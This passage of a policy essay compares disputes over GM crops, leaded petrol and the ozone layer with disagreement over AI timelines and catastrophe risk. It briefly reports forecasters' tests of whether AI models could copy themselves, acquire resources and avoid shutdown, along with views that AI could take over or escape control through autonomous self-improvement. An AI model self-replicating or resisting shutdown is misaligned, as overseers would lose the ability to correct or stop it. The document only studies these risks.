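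That procedure puts the burden of proof mainly on the government that wants to restrict trade. WTO members must base food safety measures on a risk assessment. They can act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, but must then look for more. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in living GM organisms adopted in 2000, gives importing countries more freedom. They may refuse an organism even if scientists are uncertain about the harm, and may require the exporter to pay for the risk assessment. More than 170 countries have joined, but none of the three that complained about Europe has, and the WTO panel declined to apply the protocol to them. Europeans and Americans were repeating the argument between Henderson and his colleagues in 1925, but now each side could cite a treaty.

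Scientists meanwhile came to broadly agree that GM food was safe. The European Commission concluded in 2010, based on 130 research projects, that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016, the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were worse for human health than other crops. But in surveys by the Pew Research Center in 2014, only 37% of American adults said GM foods were safe to eat, compared with 88% of the members of a large American scientific society.

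Critics of GM crops have made some bad arguments. In 2012 a French team published a study that seemed to show tumours in rats fed GM maize, and the journal retracted it the next year because the team had used too few rats to support any conclusion. But food safety was only one of the critics' concerns. British field trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds, bees and butterflies in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in conventional fields, because the weedkiller those crops tolerate works so well. Fields of GM maize had more weeds and insects than fields of conventional maize. The National Academies found that weeds resistant to the weedkiller had become a serious problem, and saw no sign that GM crops had made national yields grow faster. In 2009, 26 American insect specialists complained to the EPA that seed companies' licences kept them from doing independent research on the crops,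 and the Bureau of Mines case gave people reason to take the complaint seriously.

Evidence on safety may be irrelevant to many opponents of GM food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed American adults and found that 71% of those who opposed GM food were moral absolutists, who said it should be prohibited no matter how large the benefits and how small the risks. It is easy to take such a stand in a survey, and some of them might change their minds if the benefits were large and obvious. But another safety study is unlikely to persuade them.

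In 2015, the EU found a way around the disagreement by letting its members ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social impact, without disputing its safety. Seventeen countries and parts of two others soon did so. This has worked tolerably well because one country's decision to grow or refuse a crop usually has little effect on its neighbours, but it would not work for a danger that crosses borders.

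Disputes about evidence delayed precautions against leaded petrol and fossil fuels, but in Europe they delayed the use of genetically modified crops. Delaying a product can also do harm, most plausibly in the case of golden rice, which scientists engineered around 2000 to supply vitamin A to poor children. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 because of the remaining scientific uncertainty. A long dispute favours whatever the law allows in the meantime. It would therefore benefit an AI developer that can release a model without permission, as it did Ethyl, and hold back one that needs approval first, as it did seed companies in Europe.

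### A test for manufactured doubt

People losing an argument often accuse the other side of spreading doubt dishonestly. The best test of such an accusation is whether those who spread the doubt privately knew something that contradicted their public claims. To be convincing evidence of this, a private document should address the same question as the public statement, and the people responsible for the statement should have known what the document contained.

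ExxonMobil's claims about climate models fail this test of honesty, because its managers had seen the forecasts. Midgley's April 1925 claim that tetraethyl lead was the only known material that could prevent knocking also fails. Kovarik found that Midgley had described the effects of alcohol and benzene in a paper three years earlier, and had called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research, was more careful. He told the 1925 conference that other fuels could prevent knocking, but that the industry could not get the same result with most ordinary petrol.

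Barth found no sign that the Soviet seismologists of 1959 doubted their own arguments. European governments that refused GM crops generally said openly that they wanted more precaution. The clearest evidence of deception in the GM dispute concerns the industry. In a 2015 email released in a lawsuit, a scientist at the seed company Monsanto suggested that its staff could write a paper for outside experts to sign, and recalled that they had handled an influential 2000 review of the weedkiller glyphosate that way. The journal retracted the review in 2025. This discredits the review, but it does not show that glyphosate causes cancer or that GM crops are unsafe to eat.

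Kehoe is the hardest case. He may well have believed that lead in petrol was harmless, because almost all the research he knew was his own. A company can also avoid contradicting what it privately knows by not investigating, as Midgley's colleagues did when they sold leaded petrol without testing it. The test should therefore also cover whether the people asking for proof have prevented others from looking for it.

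The test also tends to produce results late. Journalists published Exxon's memos in 2015, 33 years after the 1982 forecast, and many of the tobacco companies' files became public only when states sued the companies in the 1990s. To apply the test while it is still making a decision, a government needs the power to demand companies' internal results, or company employees must be willing to disclose them.

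## Do disputed facts cause the deadlock, or do interests?

Negotiations can fail even when nobody is lying, because some of the people who would have to agree stand to lose from the agreement. Several political scientists think this is usually what happens. They argue that people dispute evidence because they already want different things, so settling the evidence would not end the disagreement. If they are right, better shared knowledge about AI would do little to bring about agreement on it. The 1987 treaty on the ozone layer is a good test, because governments accepted costly limits while the main scientific questions were still open.

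### When research feeds a dispute

Science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that research can make a political dispute harder to end. Nature is so complicated, he argues, that honest scientists can assemble different sets of true facts into different pictures of it. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". For example, someone who wants to cut carbon emissions can cite climate models that predict more extreme weather, while an opponent can cite research that attributes rising storm losses to people building in dangerous places. Both may be right, so neither refutes the other.

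Scientists' training affects which facts they find important. In 2001, two ecologists reported that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. Their fiercest critics, mostly people who engineered crops, attacked the laboratory technique. Their defenders mostly studied ecosystems, and one of them granted that half the paper was weak but thought the main finding stood. Sarewitz doesn't accuse either group of dishonesty. The seismologists of 1959, whose readings matched their nationalities, may also have been honest.

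He also argues that uncertainty grows when more is at stake. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for storing American nuclear waste, government researchers had estimated for over a decade that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock, which was dry enough to meet the safety standard. Under pressure from critics, the Department of Energy drilled a tunnel, and analysts found traces of atmospheric bomb tests in water 300 metres down, which meant the water must have got there in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then estimated the flow at between 1 and 30 millimetres a year, although attempts to repeat the water analysis gave inconsistent results.

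The controversy widened the range of estimates, which may have been an improvement. The earlier estimates were precise partly because the agency that wanted to build the store had paid for them. If the tunnel results were right, the critics had exposed a mistake that would have gone unnoticed with less controversy.

Sarewitz's preferred model for ending a dispute is the American presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, but counting machines rejected more than 175,000 ballots. A newspaper's recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rules for judging a ballot. The courts settled the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result without agreeing on the true count. Sarewitz concludes that societies should argue openly about values first, choose a goal, and then ask scientists how to reach it. He also suggests, half playfully,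 a "quiet period" in which anyone making a scientific claim in public must also declare their values and interests.

The analogy has a serious weakness, because a court ruling can make someone president but cannot make a nuclear waste store dry or an AI model safe. Rival states also don't accept any court that could end their disputes this way. Even within one country, a political victory may not last. Sarewitz attributes the 2002 approval of the Yucca Mountain waste store to Republican control of Washington. After power changed hands, Congress stopped funding it in 2011, and it has never opened.

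Sarewitz has a better case on climate. When he wrote, scientists had estimated for more than two decades that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, but American climate policy continued to swing with elections. *The Trouble With Climate Science*, a 2010 Slate article, had already complained that 20 years and $25 billion of government research had left the controversy more bitter than ever. Sarewitz would expect this, though nobody knows how bitter the controversy would have been without the research.

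### Who pays at home

Most economists describe climate change as a collective action problem in which each country is tempted to free-ride, leaving the others to pay for cutting emissions. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2018) reviews the evidence for this model and finds it weak for so influential a theory. The paper argues that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do and whether or not a treaty deals with free-riding. The European Union, for example, opened its carbon market in 2005 even though the United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, no other country followed.

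Aklin and Mildenberger think the main conflict over climate policy is within each country, between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. A coal company and a solar panel maker can believe the same temperature forecast and lobby for opposite laws. Compensating the coal company might settle their dispute, as might an election that put the solar industry's allies in power, but a better forecast would not.

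Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that the standard models of collective action never implied that countries would copy each other or wait for a treaty. For example, suppose there are ten identical countries, and each tonne of carbon dioxide that one of them avoids is worth $5 to every one of the ten. A country that counts only its own benefit will make only the cuts that cost less than $5 a tonne, whatever the other nine do. If each country counted everybody's benefit, it would make cuts costing up to $50 a tonne. Free-riding countries would therefore cut too little, but they would still act without a treaty and without reacting to each other, as Aklin and Mildenberger observed.

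*The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2023) replies that the evidence for free-riding is still missing. Both sides have a point. If free-riding and domestic conflict predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour doesn't favour either explanation. But anyone who recommends a treaty to stop free-riding should have better evidence that free-riding is the problem.

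Voters seem to pay some attention to other countries. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) ran three experiments in ten high-emitting countries to see how foreign pledges affect public opinion. Unconditional pledges raised support for climate action in other countries, but promises to act if others did had no such effect, which is discouraging for negotiators who rely on conditional offers. Still, if voters cared only about gains and losses at home, the unconditional pledges should not have raised their support.

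### Better reasoners, further apart

If ignorance caused public disputes over risk, people who know more science should agree more. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, tested this on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also took a test of basic science and solved 14 mathematical word problems. Concern fell slightly as scores rose, with correlations of −0.05 for science and −0.09 for numeracy, the ability to use numbers. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship.)

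The researchers also asked about values. People they called hierarchical individualists, who respect traditional authority and dislike interference with business, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. Egalitarian communitarians, who want less inequality and more collective provision, rated it at 7.4. Egalitarians with higher scores were a little more worried (a correlation of 0.08), while individualists with higher scores were a little less worried (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the people best equipped to understand the evidence. The gap over the risk of nuclear power was also widest among these people.

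Kahan and colleagues explain this by each person's incentives. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who announces that she fears climate change may lose friends at work, while her opinion will have no measurable effect on the climate. It is in her interest to believe what her colleagues believe, and if she is clever, she will be better at finding reasons for it. Psychologists call this politically motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence so as to reach the conclusion one's political group favours. It makes belief a collective action problem, since everyone would gain if everyone judged the evidence fairly, but each person gains more from fitting in.

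The evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. The correlations are small, with scores accounting for less than 2% of the variation in concern within either group, whereas the groups are more than four points apart. But Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found a similar pattern in a large American survey, where people with more education and scientific knowledge were more politically divided over climate change. They found little such division over genetically modified food, so knowledge seems to divide people only when an issue has already become a mark of political identity.

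The explanation rests partly on a later experiment in which Kahan and colleagues showed Americans a table of figures. Some read that the figures described a skin cream, others that they described a ban on carrying guns. More numerate people were better at reading the skin cream figures, but on guns, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Other studies have often failed to replicate this result, known as motivated numeracy. A note in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists at least four that did not find the effect. They include a modified version that Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran on 746 Western Europeans, with immigration as the subject, and *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which fixed its analysis in advance.

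In a 2017 email, which the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) published in *Dan Kahan tells this story*, Kahan objected that an earlier study differed too much from his, including in the size and make-up of its sample, to count as a failed replication. The objection was reasonable, but a later study by Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) took such concerns into account and still did not find the effect.

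People can also polarise without any wish to protect their group. Someone who already has grounds to doubt a claim should look harder for mistakes in a study that supports it, and a better reasoner will find more of them. If people distrust the source, the same evidence from someone they trust might be enough, but if they are protecting their standing, new evidence will not help until it stops threatening that standing. Kahan's argument about incentives applies poorly to the head of an AI company or a government, whose beliefs can change what happens to everyone. She has a reason to get the answer right that the refinery worker lacks, though she also has investors or voters to please.

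### A treaty before the proof

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, threatened this ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact until radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Two other scientists had suggested in 1973 that chlorine at that height would set off a chain reaction that could destroy ozone for decades.

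The American government acted while the chemical industry was still disputing the theory. According to Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Congress held hearings within the year and dealt first with uses for which substitutes already existed. In 1977 it let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health, a much lighter burden of proof than leaded petrol's critics had faced in 1925. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans the next year. The science became less clear in 1982, when a report by the National Academy of Sciences suggested that the danger was smaller than previously thought, and opponents of regulation in Congress used the report.

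In 1985, British scientists reported that spring ozone levels over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted anything like it. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, explains in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion without visible effect. Once it passed about two parts per billion, the ozone collapsed each spring. This was a danger point like the one the poker-chip players faced, but nobody had known it existed.

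The British government opposed strict controls on CFCs and, by Benedick's account, stopped paying for the Antarctic research. American chemical companies paid for it instead. They hoped controls would prove unnecessary, but they wanted to find out whether that was true.

Formal negotiations began in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of three related chemicals called halons. At the time, most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes, and thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the latitudes where most people live. About two weeks after the signing, scientists on an expedition to Antarctica announced the first strong evidence that chlorine was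 to blame, and a panel of experts confirmed in March 1988 that CFCs and halons were responsible. The Open University's *The agreement to protect the ozone layer* adds that nobody could yet show definite harm to people or ecosystems when the protocol was signed, and that some negotiators say the hole had little influence on them.

Public alarm doesn't explain the treaty either. Pielke cites an American poll from the following winter in which ozone depletion ranked 14th out of 28 environmental problems.

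### Why governments signed

Benedick gives most of the credit to scientists. From 1984, about 150 of them from several countries worked on a joint assessment of nearly 1,100 pages. He calls an accepted body of data and analysis the "prerequisite" for a deal between governments whose positions had seemed irreconcilable. The political scientist Peter Haas reaches a similar conclusion from more than 35 interviews in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials changed the positions of the American government and of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, and that everyone else then had to take those new positions into account.

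But the same assessment was available to European governments, and they read it as a reason to wait. France's Atochem and Britain's ICI had large CFC businesses, and company executives sat on official delegations. Benedick's team once came across a European negotiating instruction written on Atochem's letterhead. Before the final talks, each side had also proposed the measure that would cost it least, one it already had in place. The Americans and their allies wanted a ban on CFCs in spray cans, and the Europeans wanted a limit on production capacity.

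DuPont had more to gain from a treaty than its rivals did, because a treaty would create a market for its new chemical, HFC-134a. Pielke points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for its main CFC in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, at 2% of its revenue in 1987 according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

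The dates don't quite fit the claim that DuPont backed regulation because it had a substitute to sell. It had held the patent for six years when it came out in support of international controls in 1986. It had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, but revived the programme only in 1986. Substitutes would cost customers more than CFCs, so they were worth developing only if governments were going to restrict CFCs, which was more likely if the science held up. Falkner attributes the company's change of position to growing scientific evidence, and rejects the idea that economic interests determined the outcome. The industry had fought regulation for over ten years, and it gave up a profitable product.

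DuPont's reversal in March 1988 is stronger evidence that the disputed facts mattered. Early that month, its chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts in CFCs. The expert panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The evidence had changed in those three weeks, while the company's patents and factories had stayed the same. The report also increased the risk of lawsuits and public anger, so DuPont may have been protecting itself, but that risk rose only because other people believed the report.

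Trade restrictions explain why countries with little interest in ozone joined the treaty. It barred members from buying CFCs from outsiders, and later from buying products that contained them. Suppose that joining costs a country 3, and that staying out costs it 0.5 in lost trade for each of its ten trading partners that has joined. If five have joined, staying out costs 2.5, so the country stays out, but if seven have, staying out costs 3.5, so it joins. The restrictions turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and they work even on a government that thinks the science is nonsense. The treaty also took effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's CFC use had ratified it, so no country risked acting almost alone. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early on that ozone was a "rich man's problem". Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990,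 a fund to help pay for the change.

These provisions explain why most of the later members joined, but not why the first ones did, since the first members had to want the treaty enough to write the restrictions.

The parties could also tighten the limits after regular reviews of the evidence by expert panels. A government that doubted the theory could accept a 50% cut and hope for reassuring results, while a government convinced by it could expect a ban to follow. In 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90. The Open University reports that by 2000, world production of CFCs was nearly 90% below its 1988 peak.

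Falkner argues that technology drove these revisions as much as science did. The big producers had committed themselves to ending CFC production before the first formal review in 1989. They were far less willing to give up HCFCs, the substitutes they had just invested in, and in 1990 they got governments to accept a voluntary end date of 2040 at the latest. HCFCs do much less damage to ozone, which partly justifies the delay. But interests could delay even the CFC phase-out. When DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, American carmakers complained that 140 million cars still needed them for air conditioning, and the government asked DuPont to continue for another year.

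Sarewitz accepts that ozone is the most obvious candidate for a dispute that science resolved. But he thinks it was scientifically easier than most, because one family of chemicals did most of the damage. He also thinks that scientific, political and technological changes reinforced each other. A simple calculation shows how they could. Suppose losing the ozone layer would cost a country 100, and controls would prevent the loss but cost 20. Controls are worth having if the country thinks the theory that these chemicals destroy ozone is at least 20% likely to be true. If substitutes reduce the cost of controls to 5, the threshold falls to 5%. A government that thinks the theory is 10% likely to be true will reject controls that cost 20 but accept them if they cost 5. If it comes to think the theory is 30% likely to be true, it will accept controls at either cost.

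Cheap substitutes therefore reduced how much the negotiators had to agree on, though the treaty still required some agreement. They had to agree only that the theory was likely enough to justify the cost of replacing CFCs, not that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. A shared assessment with wide margins of error was enough for that.

### What interests are made of

The interests people pursue depend on what they believe. CFCs were already dangerous before 1974, but nobody saw an interest in restricting them because nobody knew about the danger.

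The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits at more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country acted. On those figures, the United States did better by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. One can fairly argue that this interest is why it led the negotiations. But all the benefit estimates came from models of the atmosphere and of cancer that critics were still disputing. With the lower estimates of ozone loss that circulated in 1982, the same calculation would have shown that the United States had less to gain.

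But some interests would survive any plausible change of belief. A firm that sells only CFCs will lose from a ban however strong the evidence is, and tobacco companies still had an interest in selling cigarettes when they knew a good deal about smoking and cancer. Evidence has the most influence on those who are already close to changing sides. DuPont was probably close in 1986, but a small company with no substitutes and no other products would have been far from it.

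### Misjudging one another

Mistakes like that of the two worried players, who each took the other for a sceptic, may be common outside game theory. In 2024, Andre, Boneva and colleagues published a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, which together produce 96% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The interviewers asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 others in their country they thought would.

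| | Share willing to give 1% of income |
|---|---|
| What people said about themselves | 69% |
| What people guessed about others | 43% |

People in all 125 countries underestimated how many of their compatriots were willing to pay for climate action. Those who expected more of others were also more willing to pay. Someone who will contribute only if at least half of her neighbours do would refuse if she guessed that 43% were willing, although 69% say they are. She may share their interests and their view of the climate, and be wrong only about how many of them would contribute.

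The gap could also arise because people exaggerate their own generosity when saying yes to an interviewer costs them nothing, but judge other people's generosity quite accurately. If only 43% would really pay, people haven't underestimated each other. The survey can't rule this out, because it collected no money.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether correcting these misperceptions leads people to act. In a separate study, Andre and colleagues let Americans divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Those who were first told how many other Americans try to fight global warming gave more. In an experiment in 11 countries by Geiger and colleagues (2025), people again underestimated how many others accept climate change, but correcting them barely increased their willingness to act. Misperception seems to be common, but it is much less certain how much action it prevents.

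*Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2019), by Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley, surveyed elites and members of the public in the United States and China. It reports that every group underestimated how many people held pro-climate views, and that support for climate policy rose when people learned the true figures. Mildenberger thinks climate politics is mainly about winners and losers, so someone can evidently believe that interests come first and still think that misjudging other people's views does harm.

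### Telling the two views apart

Evidence and interests usually change together, so most of the history fits both explanations. Cases where only one changes can help distinguish them. If interests cause the deadlock, parties with the same stakes should take the same position regardless of what evidence they have seen, and new evidence should lead them to make new arguments for that position. If beliefs matter independently of interests, parties with the same stakes should disagree when they have seen different evidence, and some should change position when they see more, even when doing so hurts their interests.

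Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) tried something close to the first test. They used each country's exposure to skin cancer and the cost of giving up CFCs to predict its stance on the Montreal Protocol, and the predictions were broadly right. This is good evidence for the explanation based on interests, though exposure to skin cancer gives a government a reason to sign only if it believes the ozone layer is at risk. DuPont's three weeks in March 1988 are a small example of the second kind of test, and they support the explanation based on beliefs.

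A similar test is possible for AI. Several developers and governments could each record how likely they thought a certain dangerous behaviour was, what they would do if a test revealed it, and what they expected the others to do. They would seal their answers before they all saw the same results, so that none could falsely claim afterwards to have expected them. If their estimates still differed along commercial or national lines, interests would probably be shaping their beliefs. If the estimates converged but each still wanted to race, they would be disagreeing about what they stood to win or lose, and further evidence of danger would help only if it was strong enough to outweigh what they hoped to gain by winning. If they all wanted to stop but each expected the others to carry on, the remaining problem would be their beliefs about one another.

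## How far apart are the people who would have to agree on AI?

Developers and governments have not submitted sealed estimates that could be compared, so the best evidence of how far apart they are comes from surveys, official documents and public arguments. Disputes about AI policy are usually about one of four things: what AI can do now, how fast it will improve, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, or what regulation would do.

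The first two questions are factual, although only the first can be settled by observation. The likelihood of catastrophe is also a factual question, once people agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Regulation raises factual questions too, such as whether a delay in one country would let another overtake it. But how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk depends on values, as does who should bear the burden of proof.

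### What AI can do, and how soon

Progress in mathematics in 2026 removed a lot of doubt about the first question. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people can verify the result without trusting Anthropic, which makes it easier to check than most other claims about AI.

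The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind that month. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and cites rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason.

Evidence about the pace of AI research has been harder to interpret. On 5 November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had recently improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, with substantial uncertainty. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public.

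Many people who trusted the estimate shortened their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all mental work by the end of 2027.

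Tadepalli had earlier published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to this use of them. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. Most people who expect superintelligence to take a long time doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because that step may require data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence about that step, so they can accept all of its numbers without changing their forecast.

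Larger surveys show longer timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the American public, and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a one in four chance that it would come by 2039.

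The panel answered before the autumn's results, and such forecasts have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This is a reason to give the companies' views on speed more weight, but it is little evidence that they are right about catastrophe, because nobody has been able to score those predictions.

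### The "normal technology" view

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, offers the best-known alternative to forecasts of superintelligence. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity, as they say both utopian and dystopian predictions do. By "normal" they don't mean weak or unimportant, since they call electricity and the internet normal technologies too.

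In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence follows quickly. They also think people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

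In a note that September, prompted by an Anthropic chart of how much of its work the company hands to AI, Narayanan argued that handing over tasks is far from automating a whole process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. He expects people to keep the work that is too hard to specify, and he welcomes this bottleneck because it gives them many chances to notice problems and stay in control. A fully closed loop, in which AI develops AI without those people, could end that control, so he thinks the loop is a better target for regulation than computing power. He also quotes OpenAI, which had just written that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

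So a leading sceptic and a leading developer have named the same danger sign, though they presumably differ about how close it is. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) helps explain how this can happen by separating claims about the direction AI is heading from claims about speed and scale. People can agree on the direction without agreeing on the speed or scale.

This looks like a promising basis for a conditional bargain. Someone who thinks nobody will be able to close the loop for 20 years would expect to lose little from a ban on closing it. But the parties would have to define "fully autonomous" first. Otherwise, a company could keep one employee approving decisions she no longer understands and say that the loop was still open.

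### How likely is a catastrophe?

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt to resolve this dispute. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and gave them eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists referred by the project's funder and others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

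Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Between the start and the end, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Some of the worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians had begun paying attention to AI, not because a sceptic had persuaded them. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

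The two groups also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between them, which was nearly 23 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

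The two groups still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for such a system to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants began from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. The groups' estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%, when the question covered the next thousand years and counted very low well-being as a harm.

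The gap shows that intelligent people can spend weeks on the same evidence and barely converge. It doesn't measure how divided experts are in general, because the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed.

People with very different forecasts may still want the same policies. In the worked game of pausing and racing, even a small risk of disaster can remove the temptation to race alone if the disaster is bad enough. If we use the forecasts as that risk, someone who puts it at 20% loses the temptation when disaster is four times as bad as winning is good, while someone who puts it at 0.12% loses it when disaster is about 830 times as bad. Many people would say that extinction is worse than that. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

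Newer surveys produce figures that look wildly inconsistent, partly because they define catastrophe differently.

| Who answered | What counted as a catastrophe | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% (median) |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% (median) |
| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | 0.3% (median) |
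| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2050 | 2% (median) |
| Delphi study's experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The panel's overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which compares them with a "25% chance of human extinction" that it attributes to Dario Amodei. But at an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is much vaguer than extinction.

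The Delphi figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In this one, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before.

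A million deaths is a much lower threshold than a tenth of humanity, which is over 800 million people. The Delphi study also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise. For example, if nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the mean is 9.9% and the median is 1%.

Definitions don't explain the whole difference, though. The forecasting panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance of this happening by 2050 and, if it did, a 25% chance of it happening by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for a generally larger disaster from a single kind of risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually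 worried, and that each expert rated only the risks they specialised in.

The Delphi experts mostly expected "substantial" harm. They disagreed most about the extremes, and differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also class some of the remaining disagreements as largely empirical, such as who is exposed to a risk, and others as largely normative. More data would not settle a normative question such as whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers build.

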